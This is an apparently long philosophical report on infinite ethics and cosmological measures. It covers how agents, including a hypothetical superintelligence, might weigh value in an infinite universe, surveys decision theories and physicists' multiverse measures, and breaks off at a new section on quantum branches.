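One response is to evaluate only the change an act causes. Bostrom imagines an endless row of people who are alternately happy and unhappy, worth +1 and −1. An agent can raise one happy person's value from +1 to +2. The total value is undefined whatever the agent does, but the difference between its options is one unit, which gives it a reason to act.

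Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue on similar grounds that only a finite amount of value is ever at stake in a decision. On their view, value that an agent cannot affect is irrelevant to what it should do, and known physics keeps the affectable region finite. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, a signal sent today will never reach galaxies that are now further away than

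χ = c ∫ dt / a(t), taken from now to the infinite future.

Here c is the speed of light, and a(t) is the factor by which cosmic distances have grown by time t. If the acceleration continues, a(t) grows fast enough to keep the integral finite. Sandberg and Manheim put the limit at 14.5 billion light-years. The observable universe has a radius of 46.5 billion light-years, so we can affect only about 3 percent of its volume. They also calculate that the reachable universe can store at most 8.3 × 10^121 bits of information. Time is limited too, because ordinary matter eventually decays and black holes evaporate, leaving isolated particles that carry no trace of our decisions.

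The limit on how far a civilisation can travel depends on dark energy. The expansion of space keeps accelerating as long as w, the ratio of the dominant component's pressure to its energy density, stays below −1/3. Sandberg and Manheim rely on a 2013 review that put w at −0.98 ± 0.06. More recent data favour dark energy that changes over time, which makes it harder to extrapolate this value into the infinite future. Knobe and colleagues note that if dark energy eventually vanished, there would be no such limit. Even then, a civilisation would have settled only a finite volume at any given date, and endless growth would also require matter that never decays.

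If the region an agent can affect is finite, ordinary addition works inside it. A superintelligence could add up the good and bad effects of each plan and choose the best, ignoring the rest of the universe. This avoids paralysis without making everything depend on whether some kind of thing exists at all.

However, the approach has significant drawbacks. The agent has to do good even though it knows that this won't change the total value of the world. Bostrom considers this a problem for consequentialists, who wanted right acts to be those that make the world better. The agent's goal also depends on its location. Two superintelligences with identical values, in galaxies that can never exchange signals, would no longer share an aim, because each would count only what happened in its own region.

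The approach also depends on current physics being right. Bostrom points out that a reasonable agent gives some probability to current physics being wrong in a way that would let the agent affect infinitely many lives. The expected difference between its options may then be infinite or undefined, and unlikely possibilities could again dominate its decision. He considers a rule that ignores everything beyond the reach of light, whatever the true laws are, but this rule would wrongly leave out people there if we could in fact influence them. In some cosmologies, such as an infinite universe that goes through endless cycles, even effects that travel no faster than light could reach infinitely many lives.

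Sandberg and Manheim accept that the chance of such physics is not zero. They argue that some probabilities are too small to matter, because no evidence the agent could gather would convince it that the event had occurred. They estimate that evidence can favour a claim by odds of at most about e^(10^123) to 1, so this argument excludes only probabilities below about 1 in e^(10^123). The chance that present cosmology is badly mistaken is much larger. They concede that any chance of error in their argument "would lead to an expected infinite value".

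They also allow an exception within known physics. Boltzmann brains may keep forming long after our influence has otherwise faded, but an act that destroyed the space where they would form, such as triggering the decay of our vacuum, could prevent this.

### Choosing for every copy

An agent might also influence infinitely many people without causing anything to happen to them. The essay *On infinite ethics* distinguishes causal from acausal ways of having infinite influence and says the causal way "requires funkier science". The acausal way depends on copies of the agent. If they reason as the agent does, its choice is closely connected with theirs, even though no signal passes between them.

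Bostrom calls one version of this idea the aggregate act approach. He uses "YOU" to mean all the physical copies of a person taken together. When you rescue one drowning child, YOU rescue infinitely many. If your copies are spread fairly evenly through space, these rescues raise the density of well-being by a finite amount.

Suppose that each pocket universe is finite, that there is an agreed order for counting them, and that one in every N contains a copy of a certain superintelligence. Each copy can save a billion lives. The first M pocket universes contain about M/N copies. If all the copies act, they save about 10^9 × M/N lives, so the density of lives saved rises from zero to 10^9/N per pocket universe, however large M becomes. If N is one million, for example, the density is 1,000 lives per pocket universe.

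| Pocket universes counted | Lives saved per pocket universe if one copy acts | Lives saved per pocket universe if all copies act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 trillion | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| In the limit | 0 | 1,000 |

A realistic N would be far larger, making the density tiny. This does not affect how two policies compare, because both densities are divided by the same N.

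Chance events may lead some copies to choose differently. Let p be the share of copies the agent expects to save lives if it does so itself, and q the share it expects to do so if it refuses. The expected density then differs between the two choices by (p − q) × 10^9/N. Knutzen's argument implies that p and q are equal, because the ratio is two thirds whatever the agent does. For software on reliable hardware, p should be close to one and q close to zero. In an infinite universe, infinitely many copies would still malfunction and do the opposite, but they would be a small share of all copies.

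This approach would also make an agent less prone to fanaticism. Otherwise, the most likely ways to affect infinite value are exotic, such as a future technology that creates endless lives. The approach links saving a drowning child to infinitely many rescues, and Bostrom notes that this link is much stronger than any connection between our acts and the exotic cases. This advantage disappears if the agent also recognises larger infinities that take priority over smaller ones. Totals stay undefined even when infinitely many agents act together, so the approach needs a density, and therefore an order of counting.

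### Why decision theories disagree

Whether an agent may reason in this way depends on its decision theory. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* explains the dispute with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate, which gives every other player $2, or to defect, which gives the defector $5. Each cares only about their own winnings. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting than by cooperating. But if all twenty defect, each gets $5, and if all twenty cooperate, each gets $38. If the players are exact copies in identical circumstances, and their reasoning involves no chance, they will all choose alike, so each player can only get $5 or $38.

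Causal decision theory still recommends defecting, because it evaluates an option by what the option would cause, and no player's choice causes another's. A superintelligence that follows this theory likewise treats the share of its copies that save lives as a fixed number s, so the density is s × 10^9/N whether it acts or not. Knobe and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. They describe a novelist who is deciding whether to work or watch television and has infinitely many copies facing the same decision. They acknowledge that by working, the novelist would maximise the expected frequency of copies who work, but they presuppose that choosing on that basis would be a mistake, because the novelist has no causal effect on those copies.

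Evidential decision theory evaluates an option by what the agent should expect if it learned that it had chosen that option. Choosing to save lives is strong evidence that the copies do so too, so the agent uses different values for p and q. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, leads to the same choice for a different reason. The agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure that all its copies also run, so if the procedure returned "refuse" for the agent, it would return "refuse" for every copy. The agent therefore chooses the output that would have the best results.

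Critics usually object that evidential decision theory treats evidence of a good outcome as a cause of one. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Refusing a cigarette might be evidence that you lack the gene, but it would not protect you from cancer. Defenders can reply that copies of an agent are different because they go through the same reasoning that produces the agent's choice. In Oesterheld's game, agents who act on this connection also end up richer.

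Professional philosophers are divided. Their standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would leave a smaller, visible sum behind. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30 percent would take both sums, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20 percent only the closed box. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both, but Oesterheld finds the arguments against causal decision theory more convincing.

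An agent's choice can also stop being evidence about its copies' choices if the agent learns too much about them beforehand. In another of Oesterheld's cases, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting the players tells you that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Your own choice then gives you almost no new information about theirs, so you lose the evidential reason to cooperate. Knutzen's ratio would have the same effect on a superintelligence that knew it in advance. But to work out how often its copies save lives, it would have to work out what reasoning like its own leads to, which is the question it is trying to answer. It could also commit to a policy before looking at such evidence, and Oesterheld favours decision theories that build this in.

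A superintelligence might keep the decision theory it starts with. Oesterheld shows that an agent following causal decision theory would commit itself to cooperating with copies that someone will make of it tomorrow, since it can still influence them, but not with copies that already exist in other pocket universes. He therefore thinks it may be especially important that future superintelligent systems reason correctly about decision theory from the beginning.

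Oesterheld argues that an agent's choices are correlated not only with those of its copies, but also with those of agents who reason similarly and want different things. Imagine a superintelligence that cares only about reducing suffering, in a place where little suffering is left. It can reduce suffering slightly more, a gain of 1, or build a happy and artistic society that agents elsewhere would value at 100. Building the society would be evidence that distant agents with other values relieve suffering when doing so takes little away from their own goals. He concludes that all such agents should promote a weighted compromise between their values. In an infinite universe, the terms of that compromise could depend on a measure, because the agents would need to know how common each set of values is.

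Sandberg and Manheim are unpersuaded by this use of non-causal decision theories. People usually defend these theories by arguing that they lead to better consequences, so Sandberg and Manheim find it "a bit perverse" to use them against the kind of consequentialism that supports them. This objection has some force if the result is an infinite value that disrupts every decision, but less if the agent compares finite densities, because it is then still choosing the policy with the best consequences.

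An agent can also adopt the approach without settling the dispute. Bostrom suggests that a causal decision theorist could treat it as a moral principle, much as some consequentialists judge an act by what would happen if everyone followed the rule behind it.

### Where the weights go

A measure can therefore affect an agent's decisions in two ways. An agent that chooses for all its copies uses the measure to weigh all the consequences, across the universe, of their adopting a given policy. If an agent counts only the difference it causes, it weighs only events in the region it can affect. A single event makes up a zero fraction of an infinite total, so this second agent uses the relative weights of different kinds of events, such as a life lived now and a similar life lived later.

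In simple cases, both agents rank plans in the same order. In the toy universe where each round of delay halves the weight of a life, an agent that counts locally would wait three rounds to support ten times as many lives. If copies of the agent occur with density d and all make the same choice, both plans' scores are multiplied by d, so waiting is still better. *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications* reaches a similar conclusion using Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, under which altruists who want to reduce suffering should act the same way however many copies of them exist.

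The rankings can differ when an agent's choice correlates with choices that other agents face in different situations, or when the agent is unsure which cosmology is true and the candidates contain copies at different densities. From here on, this report applies weights either to policies that copies share or to the local differences an agent makes, and specifies which only where it changes the result.

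## The measures physicists have proposed

Most cosmological measures give the odds of two types of event as N1/N2, the ratio of how often each occurs inside a cutoff. They differ in where they put the cutoff. A global cutoff includes events up to a given time on a chosen clock, and the odds are the limit of the ratio as that time goes to infinity, as in Guth and Vanchurin's definition. A local cutoff includes only the region around one path through spacetime. That region is usually finite, so most local cutoffs need no limit.

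Freivogel (2011), in *Making predictions in the multiverse*, a survey of the field, explains that volume grows exponentially in eternal inflation, so a fixed share of the events counted lies close to the cutoff, however late it comes. Moving or bending the cutoff can therefore change the ratio by an enormous factor. In a universe that grew slowly, the position of the cutoff would matter less and less as the region expanded.

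### Why physicists count at all

Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007) explain in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* why physicists need to count observations, not just ask whether a theory allows one to occur somewhere. Suppose one theory gives an electron a one-in-a-million chance of being measured as spin up, and a rival gives it a one-in-a-million chance of being measured as spin down. A single measurement should almost settle the matter. But if L laboratories perform the experiment, the chance that at least one sees an outcome of probability ε is 1 − (1 − ε)^L. With a billion laboratories, this is almost exactly 1 for either outcome under either theory, so a physicist who asked only whether the outcome occurs somewhere would learn nothing from the measurement.

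James Hartle and Mark Srednicki favoured such a prescription. Bousso and colleagues reply that it would end experimental science, since nobody could reject a theory without knowing how many other laboratories exist. Science has succeeded by assuming that our laboratory is typical. The prescription resembles presence-or-absence fanaticism in ethics, because both ignore how common a thing is once it exists somewhere.

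### The proper-time cutoff

The simplest global rule uses ordinary clocks. Physicists start with a small patch of inflating space and imagine a clock at every point, falling freely from then on. They call the path of a freely falling object a geodesic, and the time a clock records along its own path proper time. They count the observations of each kind completed before the clocks read τ, then take the limit of the ratio between these counts as τ increases. Andrei Linde and his collaborators introduced several such time variables in 1993, and Alexander Vilenkin proposed using one as a cutoff in 1995.

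The rule needs little information about how the universe began. At late times the total volume keeps growing, but the proportions of different events inside it approach constant values, so the result does not depend on the starting patch. Most global cutoffs share this property.

The rule nevertheless conflicts violently with observation. The vacuum that expands fastest sets the overall growth rate, which Bousso and colleagues call H_big. In string theory this vacuum probably expands by a large factor in about one Planck time, roughly 5 × 10^-44 seconds. Now compare observers who live 13.7 billion years after their local big bang, as we do, with observers who live 13 billion years after theirs. A pocket universe must form at least 13.7 billion years before the cutoff to contain observers of our age. For the younger observers, it can form 700 million years later. During those 700 million years,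 the volume in which pocket universes form grows by a factor of about

exp(3 × 0.7 billion years × H_big) ≈ exp(10^60).

Pocket universes with observers at 13 billion years therefore outnumber those with observers at 13.7 billion years by a factor of about exp(10^60). The younger ones may contain somewhat fewer observers each, but that difference is far too small to offset a factor of this size. This mismatch, called the youngness problem, appears at every cutoff time, so moving the cutoff later does not help.

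The choice of 13 billion years is arbitrary, and even observers one minute younger than us would vastly outnumber us. The most likely observers would be "Boltzmann babies", which form through rare fluctuations in the hot, dense early universe. The background radiation cools as a pocket universe ages, so the measure also predicts that we should almost certainly find it hotter than 2.7 K. Bousso and colleagues tried several modifications of the measure and found none that made 2.7 K a typical reading.

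### The scale-factor cutoff

The scale-factor cutoff solves the youngness problem by changing the clock. Its time t advances according to

dt = H dτ,

where τ is proper time and H is the rate at which the surrounding space expands. Equivalently, t = ln a, where a is the factor by which lengths have grown since the start. When t increases by 1, lengths grow by a factor of about 2.7 and volumes by a factor of about 20, whether this takes a tiny fraction of a second or billions of years. A fast-expanding vacuum therefore gains no advantage over a slow one.

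*Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (De Simone, Guth and colleagues, 2008) describes the rule using imaginary dust. The dust starts evenly spread over the starting patch and falls freely, thinning out as space expands. The cutoff comes wherever the dust's density drops below a chosen level, and the measure keeps only the events that happen before then.

Under this rule, observers who live when the universe is 13 billion years old have only a small advantage over those who live when it is 13.7 billion years old. Lengths in our universe grow by about 5 percent in 700 million years, so volumes grow by about 16 percent, and the younger observers' advantage is roughly that size. This doesn't conflict with anything we observe.

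Scale-factor time nearly stops inside galaxies, because space there has stopped expanding and the dust no longer thins. This is a problem because the rule, taken literally, would include almost the entire lifetime of any galaxy that forms before the cutoff. De Simone and colleagues consider several ways to smooth the clock over larger regions. One is to apply the cutoff first in the emptier regions and then exclude everything that light from there could reach. They find none clearly more plausible than the others, and the versions generally give different predictions. Freivogel says it "just seems wrong" that predictions should depend on how matter moves around our galaxy.

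The clock also needs very exact tuning. *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (Linde and Noorbala, 2010) places it in a family of clocks labeled by a number β. Under each clock, a region's weight grows by a factor of exp(3H^β Δt) over a short time Δt. Proper time corresponds to β = 1 and scale-factor time to β = 0. Every positive β leads to a youngness problem, and every negative β leads to the opposite problem, in which most observers live in cold, empty space. This may mean that β = 0 is special, or that predictions this sensitive to the choice of clock are not physical.

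### Light-cone time

Light-cone time dates an event by how much of the future it can influence. Take an event and find everywhere that light from it could ever reach, which physicists call its future light cone. Some of the geodesics that left the starting patch eventually enter this region. Trace them back to the patch and measure the volume ε that they occupied there. The event's light-cone time is

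t = −(1/3) log ε.

In an expanding universe, a later event can generally reach fewer of the geodesics, so its ε is smaller and its t is larger. The measure keeps only events whose light cones capture more than some minimum volume, then lowers that minimum towards zero.

The idea comes from holography, the hypothesis that a theory without gravity, defined on the boundary of a region, can fully describe what happens inside it. Physicists have a precise version for some model universes with negative vacuum energy. In those models, ignoring small distances on the boundary corresponds to cutting off the outermost part of the interior. The boundary of an eternally inflating universe would lie in the infinite future, so ignoring small distances there should correspond to ignoring late events. Jaume Garriga and Vilenkin suggested a cutoff based on this analogy, and Raphael Bousso then proposed light-cone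 time as a simple way to apply it.

Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues later removed the need for a starting patch by measuring the volume directly on the future boundary, in *Boundary definition of a multiverse measure* (2010). Distances on the boundary are infinite, so they first have to rescale it to a finite size. Different rescalings could lead to different measures, and they propose the one that gives the boundary the same curvature everywhere. In a simplified model, the new version gives the same probabilities as the old one.

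Light-cone time has an advantage over scale-factor time inside galaxies, because most of the geodesics in an event's light cone never enter a galaxy. But Vilenkin objects that what happens after an event can change the size of its light cone, and therefore the time the measure assigns to the event. He calls these effects "shadows of the future".

### The causal patch and the fat geodesic

The causal patch measure follows a single geodesic for its entire length and keeps only events that could send a signal to some point on it. The closely related causal diamond narrows this set to events that could also receive a signal from the geodesic.

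Bousso proposed the causal diamond in 2006 because of a lesson from black holes. Physicists once calculated that black holes destroy information, and the calculation seemed reliable because it used gravity only where gravity is weak. Freivogel and many others now think it went wrong by combining regions that cannot communicate into a single description. An eternally inflating universe consists almost entirely of such regions, since expansion carries them out of contact. On this view, the infinite number of events may come from the same mistake, and a theory should describe only what one observer could in principle examine.

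The region is finite if the geodesic is. But a geodesic that enters a vacuum with exactly zero energy might last forever, so the rule has to exclude such cases. The result also depends on where the geodesic starts, whereas the results of a global cutoff eventually stop depending on the starting conditions. A physicist who uses a single geodesic therefore needs a separate theory of how the universe began. De Simone and colleagues consider this unattractive. Defenders can reply that only the global picture, which they reject, makes results independent of the starting conditions.

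The fat geodesic measure also follows one geodesic, but it keeps only the events inside a tube of constant physical width around it. Arguments from black holes support this rule less strongly. Physicists proposed it because it turned out to be equivalent to the scale-factor cutoff.

### Why different cutoffs can agree

Physicists call an equivalence of this kind a global-local duality. *Global-Local Duality in Eternal Inflation* (2009) proves one between light-cone time and the causal patch. The two measures seem to have little in common, since light-cone time covers the whole multiverse up to a late time and the causal patch covers only the surroundings of a single path.

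We can take the causal patch around each geodesic that leaves the starting patch and average the counts from all these causal patches. An event lies in a geodesic's causal patch exactly when the geodesic enters the event's future light cone. The share of causal patches that include the event is therefore proportional to ε, the volume that defines the event's light-cone time t. Since ε = exp(−3t), this average gives later events exponentially less weight than the light-cone cutoff does.

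The light-cone cutoff takes most of its events from the last few intervals of light-cone time, while the average over patches gives most of its weight to earlier intervals. This difference would normally change the probabilities, but it doesn't once the universe has reached its steady state. Suppose the steady state produces three events of type A for every event of type B in each interval. Both methods then give A and B odds of three to one, because the ratio is the same in every interval.

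The argument requires the mix to be steady from the beginning, because a geodesic that starts in an unusual vacuum will pass through an unusual sequence of events. *The Multiverse Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2011) states that the agreement is exact only if the geodesic starts in the longest-lived vacuum with positive energy. The scale-factor cutoff agrees with the fat geodesic under the same condition, as long as the geodesics keep spreading apart.

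Freivogel concluded in 2011 that two main candidates remained after removing proposals that conflicted with observation and treating equivalent ones as the same. Both start a geodesic in the longest-lived vacuum. One counts everything in the geodesic's causal diamond, and the other counts only what lies within a fixed volume around the geodesic. The dualities make these rules look less arbitrary, since each has two quite different descriptions, but they do not show that either rule is correct.

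### Predicting the energy of empty space

Predicting the cosmological constant, the energy of empty space in the simplest model of dark energy, is the most important test these measures have passed. Weinberg's limit is about 100 times larger than the value astronomers later measured. If every positive value up to the limit were equally likely, we would have only about a 1 percent chance of finding one as low as ours. Janssen suggests that choosing more carefully which observers to count might close the gap.

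The causal diamond measure favors a small cosmological constant without any adjustment. A larger constant makes expansion accelerate sooner and leaves less matter within reach of any one geodesic. Observers in such universes therefore get less weight, even where galaxies can still form. Bousso and colleagues reported in 2007 that the measure fitted the observed value significantly better than any other proposal, even when other physical constants also varied. By 2011, according to Freivogel, both leading measures had been very successful for positive values of the cosmological constant.

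Negative values of the cosmological constant are a problem for both. A vacuum with negative energy eventually collapses, but observers may live in it first, and calculations in specific cases suggested that the leading measures give most of their weight to such observers. We observe accelerating expansion, which points to a positive value. Freivogel thought the theory too uncertain to establish a definite conflict, but listed the problem as one of his two main worries. The recent model in *The Lifespan of our Universe* has a negative underlying constant and an eventual big crunch. If the model is right, the weight on negative values would look much less like an error, but the evidence for the model is weak.

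Future discoveries could still rule out both leading measures. Both would fail if string theory turned out to contain even one vacuum that produced Boltzmann brains faster than it decayed. They could also fail by predicting the wrong properties for elementary particles, once physicists know enough about string theory's vacua to make such predictions.

### Other ways to count

The stationary measure, which Linde developed with Vitaly Vanchurin and Sergei Winitzki, uses proper time but measures it from a different starting point for each type of event. Some types begin to multiply earlier than others, and the proper-time cutoff gives those more weight. The stationary measure compares the types at equal times after each began its steady growth. In the toy universe where every pocket universe contains one happy life and, a round later, one unhappy life, the count of unhappy lives would also start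 a round later. Half of all lives would then be happy, compared with about two thirds under a common cutoff.

Linde and Noorbala support the stationary measure with a test of continuity, which compares a model in which inflation is eternal with a similar one in which it ends everywhere. The proper-time and scale-factor cutoffs give very different predictions for the two models, while the stationary measure gives similar ones. The causal diamond gives similar predictions only if the last stage of inflation is long enough. Linde and Noorbala grant that a sudden change does not prove a measure wrong. A weakness of the stationary measure is that it gives more weight to regions that grow more in volume during the last stage of inflation. According to De Simone and colleagues, we should therefore expect to observe extreme values for the strength of gravity and the unevenness of the early universe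 if the measure is right. The observed values, however, are comfortably within the ranges that allow life.

Pocket-based measures assign a weight to each type of pocket universe, then count observers inside a large sphere within a pocket of that type. They too tend to predict extreme values for the unevenness of the early universe, and most physicists have abandoned them.

Don Page replaces totals with averages. His volume averaging uses the number of observations per unit of space at each time, so an expanding universe gains no weight by becoming larger. This still leaves an infinite amount of time to add up, so he multiplies each moment by 1/(1 + t²), with t in Planck times, and calls this Agnesi weighting. In *Spacetime Average Density (SAD) Cosmological Measures*, Page (2014) considers the combination the best fit to observation so far, partly because it avoids the problem with negative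 values, though he admits that the formula is "quite ad hoc".

Page's newer proposals aim to avoid choosing such a formula. Let N(t) be the number of observations up to time t after the beginning, and V(t) the volume of spacetime up to then. The Maximal Average Density measure counts only the observations made before the time when N(t)/V(t) is greatest. Page rejects the usual assumption that the infinite future should determine the probabilities. He finds it implausible that our observations should depend only on the universe's late behaviour if the late universe looks much the same however it began.

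Page also asks what to count as one observation, which most proposals don't address. Ants probably make far more observations on Earth than humans do. He finds it plausible that most human observations have much greater weight than those of ants, perhaps because they are more complex, but he knows of no obvious formula for the weights. Settling where the cutoff goes would not determine how to count or weight observations.

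The census taker cutoff uses the infinitely long geodesics that the causal diamond excludes. It follows a geodesic into a zero-energy vacuum, counts every event whose signal reaches the geodesic before proper time τ, and lets τ go to infinity. Freivogel calls it the "most famous unpublished cutoff prescription". No observation had ruled it out by 2011, but whether it counts us depends on a seemingly irrelevant detail, the tension of the wall of energy that would separate our vacuum from the census taker's. Above a certain tension, the wall would accelerate away from us, and only a microscopically thin layer of our vacuum could get a signal to the census taker.

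### Whether any measure can be coherent

All these proposals might share a deeper fault. Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, argues that no measure can satisfy even a very short list of reasonable requirements. Besides the ordinary laws of probability, he assumes two axioms:

- Bayes's rule: if an observer gains no new information between two times, and everyone whose life includes either time lives through both, the measure must give the observer the same probabilities at both times.
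- Consistency: if two or more indistinguishable observers are together, they must agree on the chance of any event that they can all observe.

The condition about living through both times exists because survival can be informative. For example, a patient who wakes up after heart surgery learns something about how serious the problem was.

Olum then describes a machine that creates three people every hour, forever. In each group, one person has a blue card in a pocket and two have red cards, but nobody has looked. The three share an apartment, and everyone knows how the machine works. Each person's clock reads 12:00 when they are created. Since exactly one of the three has a blue card, and the three are indistinguishable, each must assign probability 1/3 to having it.

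The machine now closes the bedroom doors and silently rearranges the rooms into apartments for two. It pairs the two red-card holders created in hour N with the blue-card holders created in hours 2N − 1 and 2N. Time runs more slowly in some rooms, so every clock reads 12:30 when the doors open. Each apartment now contains one blue card and one red card, and nobody is left over. By the consistency axiom, each person must assign a probability of 1/2 to having the blue card. But everyone knew in advance that this would happen, so nobody has learned anything. Bayes's rule therefore requires the probability to stay at 1/3, which means that no measure can satisfy both axioms.

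The machine does physically what the two lists of happy and unhappy lives did on paper. It groups the same infinite population first in threes and then in pairs, which changes the share from one third to one half. The machine could not regroup a finite population this way, because some red-card holders would have no partner.

A global cutoff has to violate one of the two axioms. If it uses the machine's own time, it counts only pairs that have already met, so the probability changes from 1/3 to 1/2 without new information. If it uses the time that each person has experienced, the probability stays at 1/3, but some people then talk to partners whom the measure does not count. Treating the cutoff as a real end of the universe removes the contradiction, but Olum sees no reason to turn a tool for handling an infinite universe into a claim that the universe is finite.

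Guth and Vanchurin accept that probabilities can change merely because time has passed. Olum replies with an example in which you have to act on such probabilities. One of your two doors is unlocked, and nobody will touch the locks. At noon, your measure gives a 99 percent chance that the front door is the unlocked one, and you know that ten seconds later it will give a 99 percent chance to the back door. One second after noon, a tiger appears, and you are ten seconds from either door. If you run to the front door, you will be almost certain when you arrive that it is locked. If you run to the back door, you are running towards a door you now believe is locked. A superintelligence that planned with such a measure could have the same problem and might abandon a project halfway through even though it had learned nothing new.

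Olum's machine is artificial, but he argues that eternal inflation is similar enough to have the same problem. A version in which the number of people doubles every hour also leads to the contradiction. Pocket-based measures can obey both axioms in simple models, because they never separate an observer's past from their future, but they fail for other reasons. Perhaps the most promising solution is the idea behind the causal patch, that it makes no sense to describe widely separated observers as existing together. Nobody would then have to ask which of those observers they are. Olum points out that physicists would still need a specific procedure for calculating probabilities.

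### Where the problem stands

Physicists have not agreed on a measure. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) calls the choice of cutoff arbitrary and notes that proper-time, scale-factor, causal-patch and light-cone measures give widely different predictions. *End-of-the-World Branes and Inflationary Predictions for Rocky and Swampy Landscapes* (2024) cites many newer proposals, including a cutoff based on spacetime volume and another that concentrates on early times.

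The choice of measure matters less for some questions than for others. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) studies models in which inflation can end in three different ways, and finds that most approaches would lead to similar conclusions. In these models, any large region of one particular type contains infinitely many regions of the other two types, but regions of those two types contain none of the first. Every region also ends up in the same vacuum. The choice of measure matters more when a theory has several separate vacua, as string theory seems to.

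Much recent work starts from the quantum state of the whole universe and tries to derive probabilities from it. In 1983 Hartle and Stephen Hawking proposed a state for a closed universe, defined by summing over all smooth geometries with no initial boundary. For decades, physicists took this no-boundary state to imply that the probability of a universe is proportional to exp(24π²/V), where V is the energy density at the start of inflation in natural units. This strongly favours a low V, and therefore very little inflation. Using a simple model in *Consistent Evaluation of the No-Boundary Proposal* (2026), Abdalla, Antonini and colleagues find that enough inflation to explain our universe is less likely than a brief burst by a factor of about exp(10^12). If the vacuum energy is positive today, the most likely universe is empty.

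Abdalla and colleagues also argue that this traditional calculation is wrong. The geometries give each possible universe a number, but to turn that number into a probability, physicists have to divide it by another quantity that the same theory determines. Hartle and Hawking assumed that this quantity was the same for every universe. When Abdalla and colleagues calculate it, they find that it almost exactly cancels the original number, so every closed universe gets a probability of nearly 1. The probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives cannot add up to more than 1, so the theory in this form does not treat different universes as different states and makes no useful predictions.

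A related puzzle is that a closed universe appears, on fairly strong evidence, to have only one possible state, which seems incompatible with the variety of our experience. *Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe* (Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao, 2025) proposes that ordinary quantum mechanics holds approximately for an observer inside the universe, with errors that shrink exponentially as the observer becomes more complex. *It from Bit* (2026) develops a similar idea for universes with positive vacuum energy, but only in a one-dimensional toy model. *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers* (2026) argues that the presence of an observer gives the universe more than one possible state.

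Nomura and Ugajin (2026), in *Physical Predictions in Closed Quantum Gravity*, reject the division that makes every probability nearly 1. They start from what an observer already knows and use quantum mechanics to calculate the relative probabilities of what the observer might see next. They don't weight outcomes by spacetime volume, so they have no youngness problem. They need strong assumptions, including that a universe cannot begin directly in its last stage of inflation and that Boltzmann brains do not form in empty space. Their method would also be of limited use for weighting value, because it predicts what an observer might see but doesn't count the happy and unhappy lives elsewhere. An agent that wanted to know how common each kind of life is would need a further rule.

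Starting from a quantum state may not avoid eternal inflation either. *Comments on the no boundary wavefunction and slow roll inflation* (2024) considers the idea that observers like us are extremely rare. A larger universe is then more likely to contain one, which could shift the favoured history from brief inflation to eternal inflation. Oddly, this would mean you could make yourself a rare observer just by filling a hard drive with random numbers. Thomas Hertog has found a similar shift, described in *Black Holes, Gravitational Waves and Space-Time Singularities Lemaitre Conference 2024* (2026). When he includes the observer in the quantum system, and the observer has a sufficiently detailed map of the background radiation, the most probable history changes abruptly to one that begins deep in eternal inflation. Such a history could again contain infinitely many observers, and comparing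 their numbers would still require a cutoff.

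## Whether a rule for predicting should also weight value

Even if physicists agreed on a measure, an agent using it to choose between outcomes would also need value weighting, the premise that an experience counts in proportion to the weight the measure gives it.

### The premise

Let i be a kind of experience, such as an hour of a certain headache. Let u(i) be its value, positive if the experience is good and negative if it is bad, and let w(i) be the weight the measure gives it. Value weighting assigns a universe the value

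V = Σ w(i)u(i), with Σ w(i) = 1.

A physicist uses only w(i), the probability that a randomly drawn observation is of kind i. Value weighting adds two claims. The first is that a universe is as good as the weighted average of its experiences, and the second is that the weights in this average are the same ones that predict observations. An agent could accept the first claim and still want to take the weights from ethics.

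An agent raises V mainly by changing the weights. For example, curing headaches makes headaches rarer and painless hours more common, but each remaining headache is as bad as before.

If the value of every experience lies between −B and B for some limit B, V is finite, because an average cannot lie outside the range of the values it averages. This is probably the premise's main attraction, since it lets an agent compare universes whose totals are infinite. But the comparison depends heavily on the measure. Suppose each pocket universe in the earlier toy universe contains one happy life worth +1 and one unhappy life worth −1. Counting these lives pocket by pocket gives V = 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, while counting them with a common cutoff gives a V of about 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

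### One set of weights for belief and choice

One argument for using the same weights for prediction and value begins with self-interest. Suppose an agent will wake up in one of many situations, where w(i) is the probability that it finds itself in situation i and u(i) is how good that situation would be for it. If it cares only about itself, it will want to maximize Σ w(i)u(i). An impartial agent cares about others as it cares about itself, so it would be odd for it to weight their experiences differently.

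The difficulty is that a low probability differs from a low weight. If there is a 1 percent chance that a child is in pain, then probably no child is in pain, but a child whose pain has a weight of 1 percent is certainly in pain. Defenders of weighting value can answer that in an infinite universe some child is in pain whatever anyone does, so an agent cannot use that fact to choose between actions but can use the weight, which measures how common such pain is.

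Another way to close the gap is to treat weight as part of reality. Don Page, whose averaging measures came up earlier, proposes in *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology* (2014) that each theory should have one unit of probability to divide among all possible observations. For Page, an observation is a conscious perception, meaning everything that someone is aware of at one moment. Its weight is

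w(p) = the expectation value of A(p) in the quantum state of the universe,

where A(p) is an "awareness operator", a mathematical object that links the physical state to the perception p. Nobody yet knows what these operators are. Every perception with a positive weight really occurs, so nothing is left to chance. Page writes in *Consciousness and the Quantum* (2011) that a perception with a greater weight has "a greater degree of existence".

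Page's definition of goodness does not count pain for less if it exists to a lesser degree, though that would seem natural. He argues in *A Theological Argument for an Everett Multiverse* (2012) that the actual world, including God, may be the best possible one, and he measures its goodness by the pleasure minus the suffering in all conscious experiences. His later definition also refers only to how pleasant experiences are, even though the paper containing it gives every perception a weight. An unweighted sum over infinitely many perceptions may be infinite or undefined, so he arguably needs to multiply by the weights before he can call any world the best. That would still be an additional ethical step, and it would depend on the claim that existence comes in degrees.

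### The comparison with quantum branches

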